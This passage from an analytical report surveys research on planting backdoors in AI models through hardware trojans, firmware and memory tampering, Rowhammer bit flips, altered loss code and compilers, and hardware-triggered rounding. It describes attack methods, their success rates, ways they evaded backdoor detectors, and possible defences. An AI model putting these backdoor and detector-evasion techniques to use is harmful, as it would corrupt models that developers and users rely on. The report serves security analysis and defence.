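Here f is the model, w its original weights, δ the changes to them, x any picture of a stop sign, and T the trigger, a patch on the sign. In one test, penalising the number of changes directly gave a back door with only two changed weights, but they were so large that 43,739 stored weights changed, almost the whole final layer. This happened because the accelerator stores weights as small whole numbers on a scale that runs from the smallest weight to the largest, and the two large values stretched that scale. Penalising the total size of the changes worked better, reaching the same 90% success rate with seven changes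 and leaving the other weights as they were. With a smaller patch, covering 1% of the picture instead of 6.25%, the back door needed 617 changes.

Warnecke and colleagues tested the attack on VGG-16, an image classifier, which they had trained on German traffic signs. They worked out which weights to change using 30 photographs of stop signs from their own city, not the training data. They altered a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx and ran it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure. Converting the weights to the accelerator's number format lowered the attack's success rate, so they needed to change more weights. With 30 changed weights, the model misclassified 78.15% of the stop signs bearing the patch as right-of-way signs, and with 100 the rate was still only about 83%. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at around 94%, the same as for the unaltered model in that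 format. The trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and did not slow it down.

The paper describes the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters. That seems to be their share of the final layer, which has about 44,000 weights. VGG-16's earlier layers have many millions, so their share of the whole model is far smaller.

This test was more realistic than a simulation because the altered circuit ran on real hardware. But Warnecke and colleagues didn't manufacture a chip, and they loaded the new weights by reprogramming the FPGA. In an ordinary chip, the trojan would need its own hidden way to receive new weights. The attacker also needs access twice, first to the supply chain and later to the finished device. Warnecke and colleagues think that states and multinational corporations could manage this. Access to the finished device is plausible for a car that visits a workshop every year, but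 less so for hardware in a guarded data centre.

*HAMLOCK* needs less circuitry because the attacker also alters the model. The attacker changes one neuron in the first layer so that it responds strongly to a particular 3 × 3 pixel square and hardly at all to anything else. Adding a trojan to a model with a conventional back door works poorly because no single neuron reliably shows whether the trigger is present. On its own, the altered model still correctly classifies pictures containing the square. In the chip, a small circuit checks the sign of that neuron's output, which is a single bit. When it detects the trigger, a second circuit raises the model's score for the attacker's chosen answer by adding to the exponent, the part of the number that sets its scale. Adding 3 to the exponent of a positive score multiplies it by 2³ = 8, which would usually be enough to make it the highest score.

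On ordinary hardware, the altered models gave the attacker's answer for at most 0.6% of the pictures with the square. With the trojan, the one-neuron version succeeded every time, and a version that spreads the signal over three neurons succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases. The largest model tested was VGG-16, which has about 138 million weights in its standard form. Neural Cleanse, a program that searches for patches that change a model's answers, flagged none of the altered models, because the patch changes nothing unless the trojan is present.

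The trojan's circuits would take up 71 to 100 square micrometres, at most 0.1% of any accelerator in the tests. The abstract's figure for extra area and power, "as low as 0.01%", is a best case. On a compact accelerator for VGG-16, the three-neuron trojan increased power use by 3.4%. These figures are estimates from design software for an old 45-nanometre process, and again nobody manufactured a chip. The changes to the model also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by up to 2.8 percentage points, which an attentive customer might notice.

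The main limitation is that the attacker must control both the model and the hardware. *HAMLOCK* assumes that a customer gives a finished model to a dishonest manufacturer to build into a specialised chip, and it excludes commercial GPUs. This is very different from the situation of a developer who buys thousands of accelerators for training.

A larger model is not necessarily harder to attack once it is finished. In a software test, Warnecke and colleagues needed to change only five weights to attack a face-recognition model with more than ten million weights in its final layer. Li, Meng and colleagues argue in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* that flipping a single bit in memory is enough to put a back door into a finished model.

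### Steering a model while it trains

All these attacks rely on weights that stay fixed. An attacker who has a copy of them can spend weeks looking for the right change and then store the answer in the chip. During training, the right change is different at every step. To teach a back door alongside the developer's task, the attacker would have to add a second term to the usual update:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η × [g_task(t) + λ × g_door(t)]

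As before, w(t) is a weight at step t and η is the learning rate. The first gradient, g_task, comes from the developer's data. The second, g_door, points towards the attacker's chosen response to the trigger, and λ sets its strength. Both gradients depend on the current values of all the weights, so to calculate g_door, the chip would have to run the model forwards and backwards on examples of the trigger paired with the desired answers. This amounts to an extra training step, which is too much computation for a hidden circuit that takes up a fraction of 1% of the chip.

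The circuit also receives only numbers. Warnecke and colleagues point out that an accelerator receives a model in pieces, without their context, and that the circuit's designer can't supply the context in advance because the model usually doesn't exist yet.

Spreading a training run over thousands of accelerators also makes an attack harder. If only a few chips contain a trojan, averaging the gradients weakens its effect. A designer or foundry could avoid this by putting the same trojan in every chip, but the copies would be harder to coordinate. Each copy would have to detect which part of the model it was processing, and that could change whenever the operator replaced a broken machine or divided the work differently.

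No one appears to have published a demonstration of a chip trojan that plants a chosen behaviour in a model of any size during training. The closest work uses faults that an attacker causes in a working machine, and its results are a reason not to rule this out.

In *FooBaR*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021) injected faults during training into a network's activation functions, the calculations that determine how strongly each neuron responds. Because of these faults, an attacker could later solve a system of linear equations to find inputs that the finished network would misclassify in a controlled way, without injecting any more faults.

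Cai, Zhang and Yao (2022), in *On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory*, modelled an attack that flips bits in a network's intermediate values whenever it processes certain pictures with a chosen label. The network learned to associate the resulting pattern with that label. The attacker had to choose bits that would change the values enough to have a lasting effect, but not enough to ruin the training. After training, the attacker queried the network repeatedly to find a patch of pixels that made it output the chosen label. On five image models with up to 138 million weights, the patch worked almost every time, although the attack disturbed only one picture in each batch of 64. The same search on an untouched model found patches that worked less than 25% of the time.

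This method avoids the problem of changing weights, because the attacker lets the training process build the back door and looks for the trigger afterwards. But it requires faults in pictures with one particular label, and Cai and colleagues assumed that the attacker could cause them. A trojan would have to find the label among the other numbers passing through the chip. All five models had also learned from a large collection of pictures before the attack began, so the experiment does not show that the method works on a model trained from scratch.

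In *DeepVenom*, Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues caused real bit flips in a computer's memory while it was fine-tuning image models. They used rowhammer, a technique in which a program accesses one row of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. The attacker knew the new task and which public model the victim had started from, and had a small sample of the victim's data. With these, the attacker fine-tuned several copies elsewhere and looked for bits whose effect was similar in all of them. Further training tends to erase such changes, so the attack flipped bits in several rounds. With 11 to 49 flips in total, the back doors worked 97.8% of the time on average, barely reduced accuracy, and remained stable when the victim continued fine-tuning.

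So an attacker doesn't always need to know the exact weights. In these tests, copies were close enough to the victims' models for the attack to work, probably because fine-tuning starts from known values and changes them only slightly. A developer who trains a large model from scratch starts from random numbers that an outsider would not normally know. The victims also trained mainly on ordinary CPUs, not on a cluster of accelerators. The attacker flipped bits with a program prepared for one particular model, which is not possible with a fixed circuit built years earlier.

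### Outside help and cruder aims

Activating the trojan later avoids some of these objections, since a designer who doesn't know the model can leave the trojan empty and load it after the sale, as in *Evil from Within*. In principle, an attacker could combine this with the method from DeepVenom, working out the changes on copies of a public model and then sending them to a programmable trojan to make inside the chip. Nobody seems to have published an attempt. The attacker would need to reach the machine during the training run, which is hard on a disconnected cluster. A counter could still activate the trojan there, but it can't supply information about the model.

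A hidden circuit could more plausibly get the information it lacks from the supplier's own software. The driver, compiler and libraries that come with an accelerator handle much of this information, such as the shape of each layer and which chip processes which part. *HAMLOCK* relies on such help for general-purpose accelerators, where the vendor's compiler would send the altered neurons to the few arithmetic units that contain the trojan. A malicious compiler could also trigger a trojan at a chosen point during training.

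But in that case much of the back door is in the software, which outsiders can inspect more easily than a circuit and which a customer can sometimes replace. A supplier with that much control over the software could interfere with training directly, so the trojan would mainly keep the most incriminating part out of the code. A supplier of both chips and software could probably influence what a model learns, but a chip alone probably could not plant a chosen behaviour in a large model trained from scratch.

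A trojan built for a cruder attack can work without any information about the model. For example, it could waste an expensive training run by starting to corrupt occasional multiplications after several weeks. Stopping the whole cluster would be technically simpler, but if thousands of identical chips failed at once, the supplier would come under suspicion.

Whether a trojan could leak data depends largely on how much data it has to send. A trojan that smuggled out 1,000 bits a second by slightly changing the timing of network messages could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second, but would need about 500 years to leak the weights of a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters. A thief would do better to steal the key that protects the weights, but would then need another way to obtain the encrypted files.

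## Firmware, server controllers and memory tampering

An attacker can alter a chip's circuit only before packaging, but can change firmware years after the sale. An AI server contains several small computers besides its main processors, each with its own firmware, and some of them can read and change the server's memory. Researchers have found many flaws in this equipment, and by 2025 attackers were exploiting one. Most of the evidence concerns mistakes in both American and Chinese equipment that any intruder could exploit. There is much less evidence of functions that a supplier planted.

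### The computers below the operating system

When a server starts, its firmware prepares the memory and other devices, then loads the operating system, which loads any security software. Malicious firmware can therefore be active before any program that might look for it. It can also survive if the owner wipes the drives and reinstalls all the software, because it is stored on separate chips.

The usual defence is secure boot, in which each piece of code checks the digital signature of the next before running it. This stops an outsider who lacks the signing key, unless the check has a flaw, but it doesn't stop a dishonest supplier, who has the key.

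The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the server's main board that lets administrators manage the server remotely. According to TechSpot, it has its own operating system and network address, and works even when the server is switched off. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Moore (2026) says that a single BMC login gives access to the keyboard and screen, and control over the power switch, firmware updates and which disk the server starts from. The power switch is a documented feature, but it can act as a kill switch.

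A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and operating system. It handles the server's network traffic, and often encryption and security checks too, so that the main processor doesn't have to. NVIDIA, which makes the BlueField DPUs, describes them as part of every computing node in an AI data centre. A DPU is isolated from the server, so an intruder on the server cannot turn off the security functions that run on the DPU. But this isolation also makes it hard for security software on the server to monitor the DPU.

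Lyakhov and Michael, two researchers at the security company Eclypsium, exploited this isolation. *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit* presents a way around secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3, which they used to build what they call the first known DPU bootkit, malicious code that loads before the operating system. They then attacked the server's memory from the DPU.

The attack uses direct memory access (DMA), an ordinary feature of fast devices. For example, a network card writes a large incoming file straight into the server's memory, because passing every byte through the main processor would be slow. Security software runs on the main processor and watches the programs there, so it usually doesn't notice a DMA write, which involves no such program. The standard protection is a circuit called the IOMMU, which confines each device to the parts of memory the operating system has assigned to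 it. If the IOMMU is off or gives a device access to too much memory, the device can change almost anything in memory, including the operating system.

A BMC may have its own access to a server's memory. Moore's DEF CON slides list earlier research, including a 2019 project that read a server's memory from its BMC.

### Flaws in management controllers

NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in a BMC firmware package that is common in data centres, and wrote nine working exploits. NVIDIA's DGX H100 AI servers rely on BMCs, and the company warns that such a controller is "a potential compromise plane".

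In March 2025 Eclypsium reported a way to bypass the login of MegaRAC, BMC firmware from the American company AMI. The flaw had the maximum severity score, 10.0, and attackers were exploiting it by June, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025). Eclypsium's podcast *BTS #54* notes that it was the first BMC flaw on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. Neither source links the attacks to AI training.

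A server's brand doesn't reliably indicate who supplied its BMC firmware. Version 2's *Finding MegaRAC BMC assets on your network* (2022) lists Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), NVIDIA, Huawei, Inspur and Lenovo among the companies whose servers can contain MegaRAC firmware. So a buyer who chooses an American server over a Chinese one may still get firmware from the same supplier, with the same flaws.

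In August 2026 Moore disclosed more than a dozen new BMC flaws, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. *Lights Out BMC Research*, a summary by his company, runZero, names products from Dell, HPE and Supermicro in the United States, H3C in China and Fujitsu in Japan, and the open-source OpenBMC. AI companies look for such flaws too. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* credits the security testers of CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out accelerators, with finding a serious flaw in Supermicro's BMC firmware.

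Network World's *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 36,000 vulnerable BMCs that anyone could reach over the internet. A careful AI company would keep its BMCs on a separate network, which an intruder would have to break into first.

No one has shown that any of these flaws was deliberate, and there is no sign that AMI planted a back door. But a supplier could put one in a signed firmware update or disguise it as a mistake in the login code. A login bypass gives an intruder much the same access whether it was accidental or deliberate, so an operator has to guard against both.

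### Eclypsium's demonstration

In October 2026 Eclypsium showed, on an NVIDIA platform, how an attacker could use such access to change an AI model's answers. CNN reported, in a story republished by Scripps News, that the attacker generally needs to be on a network with access to a DPU or BMC, and that certain security settings have to be off. CNN doesn't list the settings, but NVIDIA's spokesperson said that strong memory access protections could block the attack, so the settings presumably included the IOMMU or something similar. From the DPU, the attacker can inspect and change the server's memory, including the model. The researchers say that the attack takes less than a minute and that the user notices nothing.

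In one test, Eclypsium changed a model's weights so that it gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, a model running on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. An attacker who can read a running model's memory can study the weights before changing them, unlike the designer of a chip trojan.

CNN gives no figures for how often the altered models produced the wrong answers or how well they answered other questions, so it is hard to judge how precise the changes were. A change that also made the model worse at everything else would be much easier to notice.

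Two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks, and NVIDIA likewise said it had found nothing the industry didn't already know. So the method is old, and Eclypsium's main addition was using it against an AI model.

Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the result. It offers to monitor AI servers, accelerators and BMCs for this kind of problem, according to its product page, *AI Infrastructure*. It also has ties to NVIDIA. Eclypsium (2025) announced that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups, and *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), a post on Eclypsium's blog, describes the demonstration as a partnership with NVIDIA. NVIDIA had announced its own security platform the month before. These interests are a reason for caution about how many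 real data centres leave the necessary protections off, though they don't make the demonstration less credible. Eclypsium told CNN only that the protections' effectiveness "depends on how they are configured and used".

The demonstration also provides little evidence about foreign suppliers in particular. Eclypsium's attacker is an intruder who must first break into the DPU or BMC. A dishonest supplier of DPU firmware could skip that step, but would still have to get past the IOMMU if the operator had set it up properly.

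### The same access during training

Eclypsium altered models that were already in use, and nobody appears to have published a similar demonstration on a training run. Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* claims that a back door in the BMC of an NVIDIA DGX server could control models, training datasets and results. The claim is part of a sales argument and isn't backed by a reported experiment, but it is plausible because the attacker would have the same access to memory during training.

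Changing the weights in memory during training is probably the least reliable approach. Later training steps can erase the change, which is why the attack in DeepVenom took several rounds. Comparing the machines' copies of the weights could also reveal the change.

A checkpoint, a copy of the weights that the developer saves at intervals, is a better target because it doesn't change once it is saved. An attacker could copy it, train a back door into it elsewhere, and replace the original with the altered version. If the cluster then crashed, training would resume from the altered weights. The final checkpoint would be an even better target, because it becomes the finished model and no further training would weaken the back door.

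For a very large model, the attacker would first have to get the checkpoint out. A trillion 16-bit weights occupy 2 terabytes, which would take almost four and a half hours to send at a gigabit per second. An operator who monitors outgoing traffic would have a good chance of noticing the transfer.

Developers can detect changes to a stored checkpoint with a hash, a short number that is calculated from the whole file and changes if anyone alters the file. But if an attacker changes the weights in memory before the server calculates the hash, the hash will match the altered file.

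Training data may be the easiest target. In many clusters the data reaches the server through the data processing unit (DPU), where an attacker could replace a few examples before the model trains on them. The stored dataset would stay intact, so an auditor who examined it later would find no sign of the tampering. Encrypting the data in transit helps only if the server decrypts it, and operators often leave decryption to the DPU.

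An attacker who only wants to stop the run needs none of this, because the BMC can switch the server off.

### Flipping bits by repeated access

Rowhammer, the technique behind DeepVenom, doesn't require control of any firmware. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Each access to a row slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. The memory refreshes each row many times a second to restore the charge. But if a program accesses one row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip, even if that bit belongs to another user.

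More than a decade ago, researchers discovered that repeatedly accessing one row of ordinary computer memory can flip bits in nearby rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits this way on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. The most sensitive bits flipped after about 12,300 accesses to one row within a refresh period of about 22 milliseconds. The researchers searched four of the card's memory banks, spending 30 hours on each, and found only eight bits that they could flip.

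One flip can ruin a model if it hits the right bit. A 16-bit weight has five bits for its exponent. Changing the highest of these from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶ = 65,536 and turns 0.01 into about 655. One such flip reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, an image classifier, from 80% to less than 0.1%. Four other image models did just as badly. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect.

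This sabotage is crude, and any user would notice it. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more powerful attack, which flipped bits in the GPU's page tables. These tables record where each program's data is in memory and so keep programs apart. After the attack, the researchers' program could read and write all of the GPU's memory. They used it to copy cryptographic keys and the weights of a language model. They also changed one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations, while it was in the GPU's memory, and the accuracy of image models fell to 0%. Checking the models' weights would not have revealed the problem, because they were still correct.

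Lin and colleagues then took full control of the server, even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some of its driver's data, and the driver trusted that data. An IOMMU can stop a device from writing to forbidden memory, but it doesn't protect the server if trusted software accepts false data from the device.

### The limits of error-correcting memory

GPUHammer and GPUBreach both worked with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra bits alongside the data, which the memory controller uses to find and repair errors. On the A6000, ECC slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. Operators therefore have a reason to leave it off, and the researchers found two cloud companies that did so by default on such cards.

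NVIDIA recommends ECC as the main defence, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUThor* that it is not enough. By accessing the important rows more intensively, they caused thousands of times as many flips as GPUHammer. The ECC on these cards can correct one wrong bit in a 16-byte block and detect two. If three bits flip, it may treat them as a single error, "correct" the wrong bit and let the program continue with false data.

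With ECC on, the researchers caused 94 errors on an A6000 that ECC detected but couldn't correct, about one an hour, and one that it missed. Each detected error made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. A reset takes about 20 minutes on a cloud server, so an attacker could keep the machine down almost a quarter of the time. The GPU also kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error, long enough for the researchers to take control of the server if its IOMMU was off. With the undetected error, they could do so even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable bits took four days. These results come from a single card because the other three were in the cloud, where the provider did not let customers switch ECC on.

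The table compares these attacks with ROBBIN, an attack on ordinary computer memory.

| Attack | Hardware | Bit flips | Main effect | ECC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 8 in four banks, or 16 per gigabyte | Ruined image models with one flip | Stopped the attack |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 per gigabyte | Took control of the GPU and server | Off |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | 72,000 to 377,000 per gigabyte with ECC off | Took control of the server | Did not stop the attack on the A6000 |
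| ROBBIN | Three DDR4 memory modules in a desktop computer | 70 to 434 in models with 8-bit weights | Put a back door into image models | No test reported |

These cards are common in workstations and smaller cloud services. The accelerators that train the largest models use a different type of memory, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor flipped a bit in tests on HBM cards. HBM is not necessarily immune, however. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which an older version, HBM2, began to fail after about 20,000 accesses. The GPUBreach paper also notes that NVIDIA's security notice suggests several newer generations of its GPUs may be affected.

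Rowhammer is a physical weakness of dense memory that exists even if no supplier has tampered with the hardware. To exploit it, an attacker has to run a program on the victim's machine, which is easy when strangers share a GPU in the cloud but much harder on a cluster that one company reserves for its own training. A malicious program inside the training job could change the weights directly, so it would need Rowhammer only to take over the rest of the machine.

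### ROBBIN

Causing a bit flip is easier than causing a useful one. Li, Meng and colleagues argued that a single flip could put a back door into a finished model. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *ROBBIN* that hammering also flips other bits nearby, and that these bits differ between memory modules. When they tried the one-flip method on the most vulnerable of their three modules, the back door in a small image model worked only 67% of the time, and the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to 64%.

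ROBBIN accounts for the extra flips from the start. The attacker first maps which bits flip in a particular module. A search program then matches parts of the model to vulnerable pieces of memory so that all the flips together create the back door and do little other damage. The attacker needs a copy of the model and a way to influence where the computer puts it in memory.

Roy and colleagues tested this on modules from SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron, so the supplier's nationality offered no protection. They attacked two image models, the smaller with only about 270,000 weights. When a picture had a patch in its corner, the models gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. Their accuracy on ordinary pictures was 90% to 93% before the attack and stayed above 83% after it.

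The 90% figure somewhat overstates what the flips achieved. The patch covered about a tenth of the picture, and without any flips it fooled the smaller model 49% or 62% of the time, depending on the number format. The loss of accuracy might alert an attentive operator. On a larger image model with 1,000 categories, the back door worked 97.7% of the time and reduced accuracy by about four percentage points. The researchers have not tried the method on language models.

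One defence is to keep weights out of the memory locations that flip. This restored the smaller model's normal accuracy and left the patch no more effective than on an untouched model. But 7% to 61% of the locations were vulnerable, depending on the module, so avoiding them on the worst module would mean losing more than half its memory.

ROBBIN's flips exist only in the copy of the model in memory, so reloading the model from disk removes both the back door and the evidence of it. During training, however, the software regularly saves the weights from memory to a checkpoint. Any flips that later training steps had not overwritten would be saved too, and reloading the checkpoint would restore them.

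## Training code, libraries and compilers

Training code gives an attacker context that a hidden circuit does not. It refers by name to the model, the batch of examples, the correct answers and the loss, so an attacker who alters it can calculate at every step how to change each weight. Software is also easier than hardware to change after the sale, because a supplier can release a new version of a library every few weeks and customers often install it without reading the code.

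The attacker runs a greater risk of discovery in return, because a customer can read source code or take apart a finished program.

### A second objective in the loss

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, put a back door into models by changing only the code that computes the loss. They imagined an attacker who secretly adds the change to an open-source library and knows roughly what the library's users train, such as classifiers for photographs. The attack is "blind" because the attacker never sees the users' data, watches the code run or receives the finished model.

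The altered code first computes the ordinary loss on a batch. It then copies some of the examples, adds the trigger to them, gives them the attacker's labels and computes a second loss on these copies. If the attacker also wants to fool a particular detection method, the code adds a third loss that penalises whatever the method looks for. The training program receives a single number:

ℓ = α₀ × ℓ_main + α₁ × ℓ_door + α₂ × ℓ_evade

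Here ℓ_main is the developer's own loss, ℓ_door measures how far the model is from obeying the trigger, ℓ_evade is the optional third loss, and the α values weight the three losses. The rest of the program then reduces ℓ as it would any other loss, which trains the back door into the model.

An attacker who can't see the model can't choose the α values in advance. The model never learns the back door if α₁ is too small, and gets worse at its main task if α₁ is too large. The code calculates the α values during training instead. It computes a separate gradient for each loss, then picks the α values, none negative and all adding up to 1, that make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible. For example, if there are two losses with gradients at right angles, and the main loss's gradient is twice as long as the other, the rule gives α₀ = 0.2 and α₁ = 0.8. A small step then reduces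 both losses by the same amount.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this attack on several tasks. The table shows each model's accuracy on its intended task without and with the attack, and how often the back door worked.

| Task | Trigger and effect | Accuracy without and with the attack | Back door worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs, trained from scratch | A nine-pixel pattern makes the answer "hen" | 65.3%, 65.3% | 99% |
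| The same task, fine-tuned | A single pixel makes the answer "hen" | 69.1%, 68.9% | 99% |
| The same task, fine-tuned | A toy in the scene makes the answer "hen" | 69.1%, 68.7% | 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | Two patterns make the model add or multiply the digits | 95.8%, 96.0% | 95% |
| Counting faces | A single pixel makes the model identify four chosen people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 62% |
| Judging film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" makes any review positive | 91.4%, 91.3% | 98% |

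The film-review back door is the most worrying. The others work only if someone puts the trigger into a picture, but any reviewer who mentions the director sets this one off unknowingly. A similar back door could favour a company or a politician.

Checking the training data would not reveal the attack, because the altered examples exist only briefly in memory. Ordinary software tests might also miss it. In three of the most popular PyTorch libraries at the time, the tests checked only whether the loss had the right shape (a single number or a list, for instance), not whether its value was correct. The attack also got past three kinds of defence against back doors, and reduced accuracy on the main task by at most 0.9 percentage points.

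The extra calculations take time and memory. An attacker can reduce them by waiting until the model is nearly trained, or by altering only one batch in ten. A developer would notice the remaining slowdown only if they knew how long the run should take, and few people know that for a new model on new hardware.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a defence in which an expert checks and signs the computational graph, a map of every operation between the input and the loss. The training program would compare its own graph with the signed one at every step. This would reveal the attack because the second loss adds operations that the signed graph lacks. The defence works only if the attacker can't also alter the program that makes the comparison.

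These experiments are old, and the models were small by current standards. The film-review model had 82 million weights. But the method doesn't depend on size, because a large language model also learns by reducing a loss that code computes. An attacker would have more difficulty getting the change past the engineers of a large AI company, who may write their own training code and read each other's changes. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that anyone who inspects the code can find this sort of back door.

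### A malicious compiler

A compiler processes the model's whole calculation after the developer has finished checking the model. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered TVM, a widely used open-source compiler for AI models, so that it added a back door to every model it compiled. The compiled program checks each input for a trigger and, if it finds one, replaces the model's answer with the attacker's. The attack leaves the weights unchanged, so retraining does not help if the developer then uses the same compiler.

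The trigger can be very hard to find by chance. For text, the researchers used the distances between repetitions of the word "and". One filter for harmful content rejected a violent message but accepted a similar one with its "and"s at the right distances. Seven "and"s with nine possible distances each give 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, combinations. The researchers searched Wikipedia for their combination and found no match. For images, they changed the colours in a patch of 10 × 10 pixels too slightly for a person to see. Each pixel has three colour values, and each value holds one bit of the trigger. The patch therefore holds 300 bits, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try.

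The attack worked every time in the researchers' tests and did not change the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The researchers also looked for the back door in a compiled copy of BERT, an older language model. The back door had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a program of several tens of thousands of lines. The names of the added functions hinted at what they did, but an attacker who distributes the finished program can remove the names.

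Clifford and colleagues found no reliable defence. A user could run the model with and without a little random noise added to the input and compare the answers, because the noise would destroy this trigger. That doubles the computation, and a sturdier trigger might survive the noise. Automatic tools for finding programming errors would not detect the added code, because it contains no error, so someone would have to read the compiler's source line by line.

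This attack fits the official warnings better than most of the others, because a new accelerator needs its own compiler, or at least a new part for an existing one, and the chip's maker usually writes it. A dishonest supplier could therefore attack through the compiler without altering the chip's circuits. *ImpNet* demonstrates this only for finished models. Clifford and colleagues note that compilation for training is also vulnerable, but they did not test it. A compiler that altered the gradients would do more lasting damage, because the change would remain in the weights after the developer replaced the compiler.

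### How rounding can change an answer

The compiler doesn't have to be malicious. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits, and let a = 100, b = −100 and c = 0.04:

(a + b) + c = 0 + 0.04 = 0.04

a + (b + c) = 100 + (−99.96, which rounds to −100) = 0

If this sum is a model's score for "cat" and its score for "dog" is 0.02, the model answers "cat" when the numbers are added in the first order and "dog" when they are added in the second. The answers differ even though both machines rounded correctly at every step.

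AI models often use numbers with about seven significant digits, so rounding differences are usually tiny. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding the squares of 10,000 numbers that all equal 0.01, which should come to exactly 1. NVIDIA's A100 accelerator returned about 0.99999994 and its H100 about 0.99999905, because the two chips grouped the additions differently. Such a difference matters only when two scores are almost equal, which seldom happens by accident but which an attacker can arrange.

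### A back door that compilation activates

Compilers change the order of calculations to make a model faster. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) used this reordering to build models that ignore a trigger until somebody compiles them with an ordinary, unaltered compiler. In their scenario, an attacker publishes such a model on a site like Hugging Face, where developers download ready-made models. The victim tests it, finds nothing wrong and compiles it for use.

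The researchers first confirmed that compilation is normally harmless. They compiled three image models with three compilers and tested each version on 100 pictures. The scores changed by at most about a millionth, and no answer changed.

The researchers then had to make a difference of that size change the model's answer. They split a model at its first activation function, which in many models passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. They designed a trigger that produces unusually large values at this point, and chose a threshold between the values it produces in the original and compiled models. Suppose the trigger produces 4.9999999 in the original and 5.0000001 after compilation. With a threshold of 5, the activation function outputs zero in the original and a very small positive number in the compiled model. The researchers trained the later layers to give the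 attacker's answer whenever this output is above zero, and the correct answer otherwise.

The researchers tested the attack on six image models with three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime), on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA RTX 6000 graphics card. The trigger produced the attacker's answer about as often as chance before compilation, and in 96.6% to 100% of cases afterwards. The abstract reports 100%, but the most complex models fell slightly short. On ordinary pictures, the original and compiled models gave the same answer more than 99.9% of the time, so a developer comparing them would see almost no difference.

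Four programs that search for back doors rated the uncompiled models about as normal as clean ones. The attack lowered accuracy by up to three percentage points, but the victim has no clean version of the model to compare with. It also worked with NVIDIA's compiler TensorRT and on two small language models that classify text. In one test, the researchers designed the back door to work only with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU. It worked 99.8% of the time there, and no more often than chance on the five other combinations of compiler and hardware.

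Fine-tuning the models before compiling them weakened the back door but didn't remove it. Its success rate fell from nearly 100% to 24%, 18% and 5% on the three models in this test, compared with about 10%, 10% and 1% expected by chance. Methods for proving a compiler correct don't yet solve the problem, because they are designed to find logic errors rather than the effects of rounding.

Chen and colleagues also tested 100 of the most popular image models on Hugging Face, one of which had more than 220 million downloads. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had tampered with these models. They looked for inputs whose classification changes with compilation, and found such "natural triggers" in 31 of the models. To produce them, the researchers first had to adjust a picture until the model's two highest scores were almost equal, so that compilation switched the answer from one to the other.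 The resulting triggers were large. The experiment shows that rounding can affect real models, but natural triggers give an attacker far less control than a planted back door.

The obvious precaution is to test the compiled model as well as the original. This is difficult because many detection programs need to calculate gradients, and a compiled model often lacks the functions to do this.

### One model, two chips

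Möller and colleagues built a back door that is triggered by the chip running the model. The attacker picks a picture with no special pattern and alters the model so that it classifies the picture correctly on one accelerator and wrongly on another. A company might develop a product on cheap graphics cards and run it on more powerful ones. If it then used the development machines to investigate an error, the model would classify the picture correctly.

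The method alternates between two steps. First the attacker adjusts the weights until the model's two highest scores for the picture are nearly equal, while keeping the rest of the model as close to the original as possible. Then the attacker looks for small changes that cause rounding to make a different score highest on each chip. One change reorders the weights in a way that is mathematically equivalent but alters the order of the additions. The other flips five bits in the weights. The method succeeded within six rounds. In each round, the researchers produced 256 variants and discarded any that kept less than 95% of the original model's performance.

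The experiments used three image models and five NVIDIA configurations, including an A100 that software had divided into smaller virtual parts. For each accelerator, the table gives two attack success rates, both using 32-bit numbers. The rate before the slash is the average for attacks meant to make that accelerator disagree with one other. The rate after it is for attacks meant to make only that accelerator answer incorrectly.

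| Accelerator | Vision Transformer | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 94% / 64% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 94% |
| A100 | 98% / 90% | 75% / 99% | 100% / 98% |
| A100, divided | 98% / 93% | 75% / not tested | 100% / 94% |
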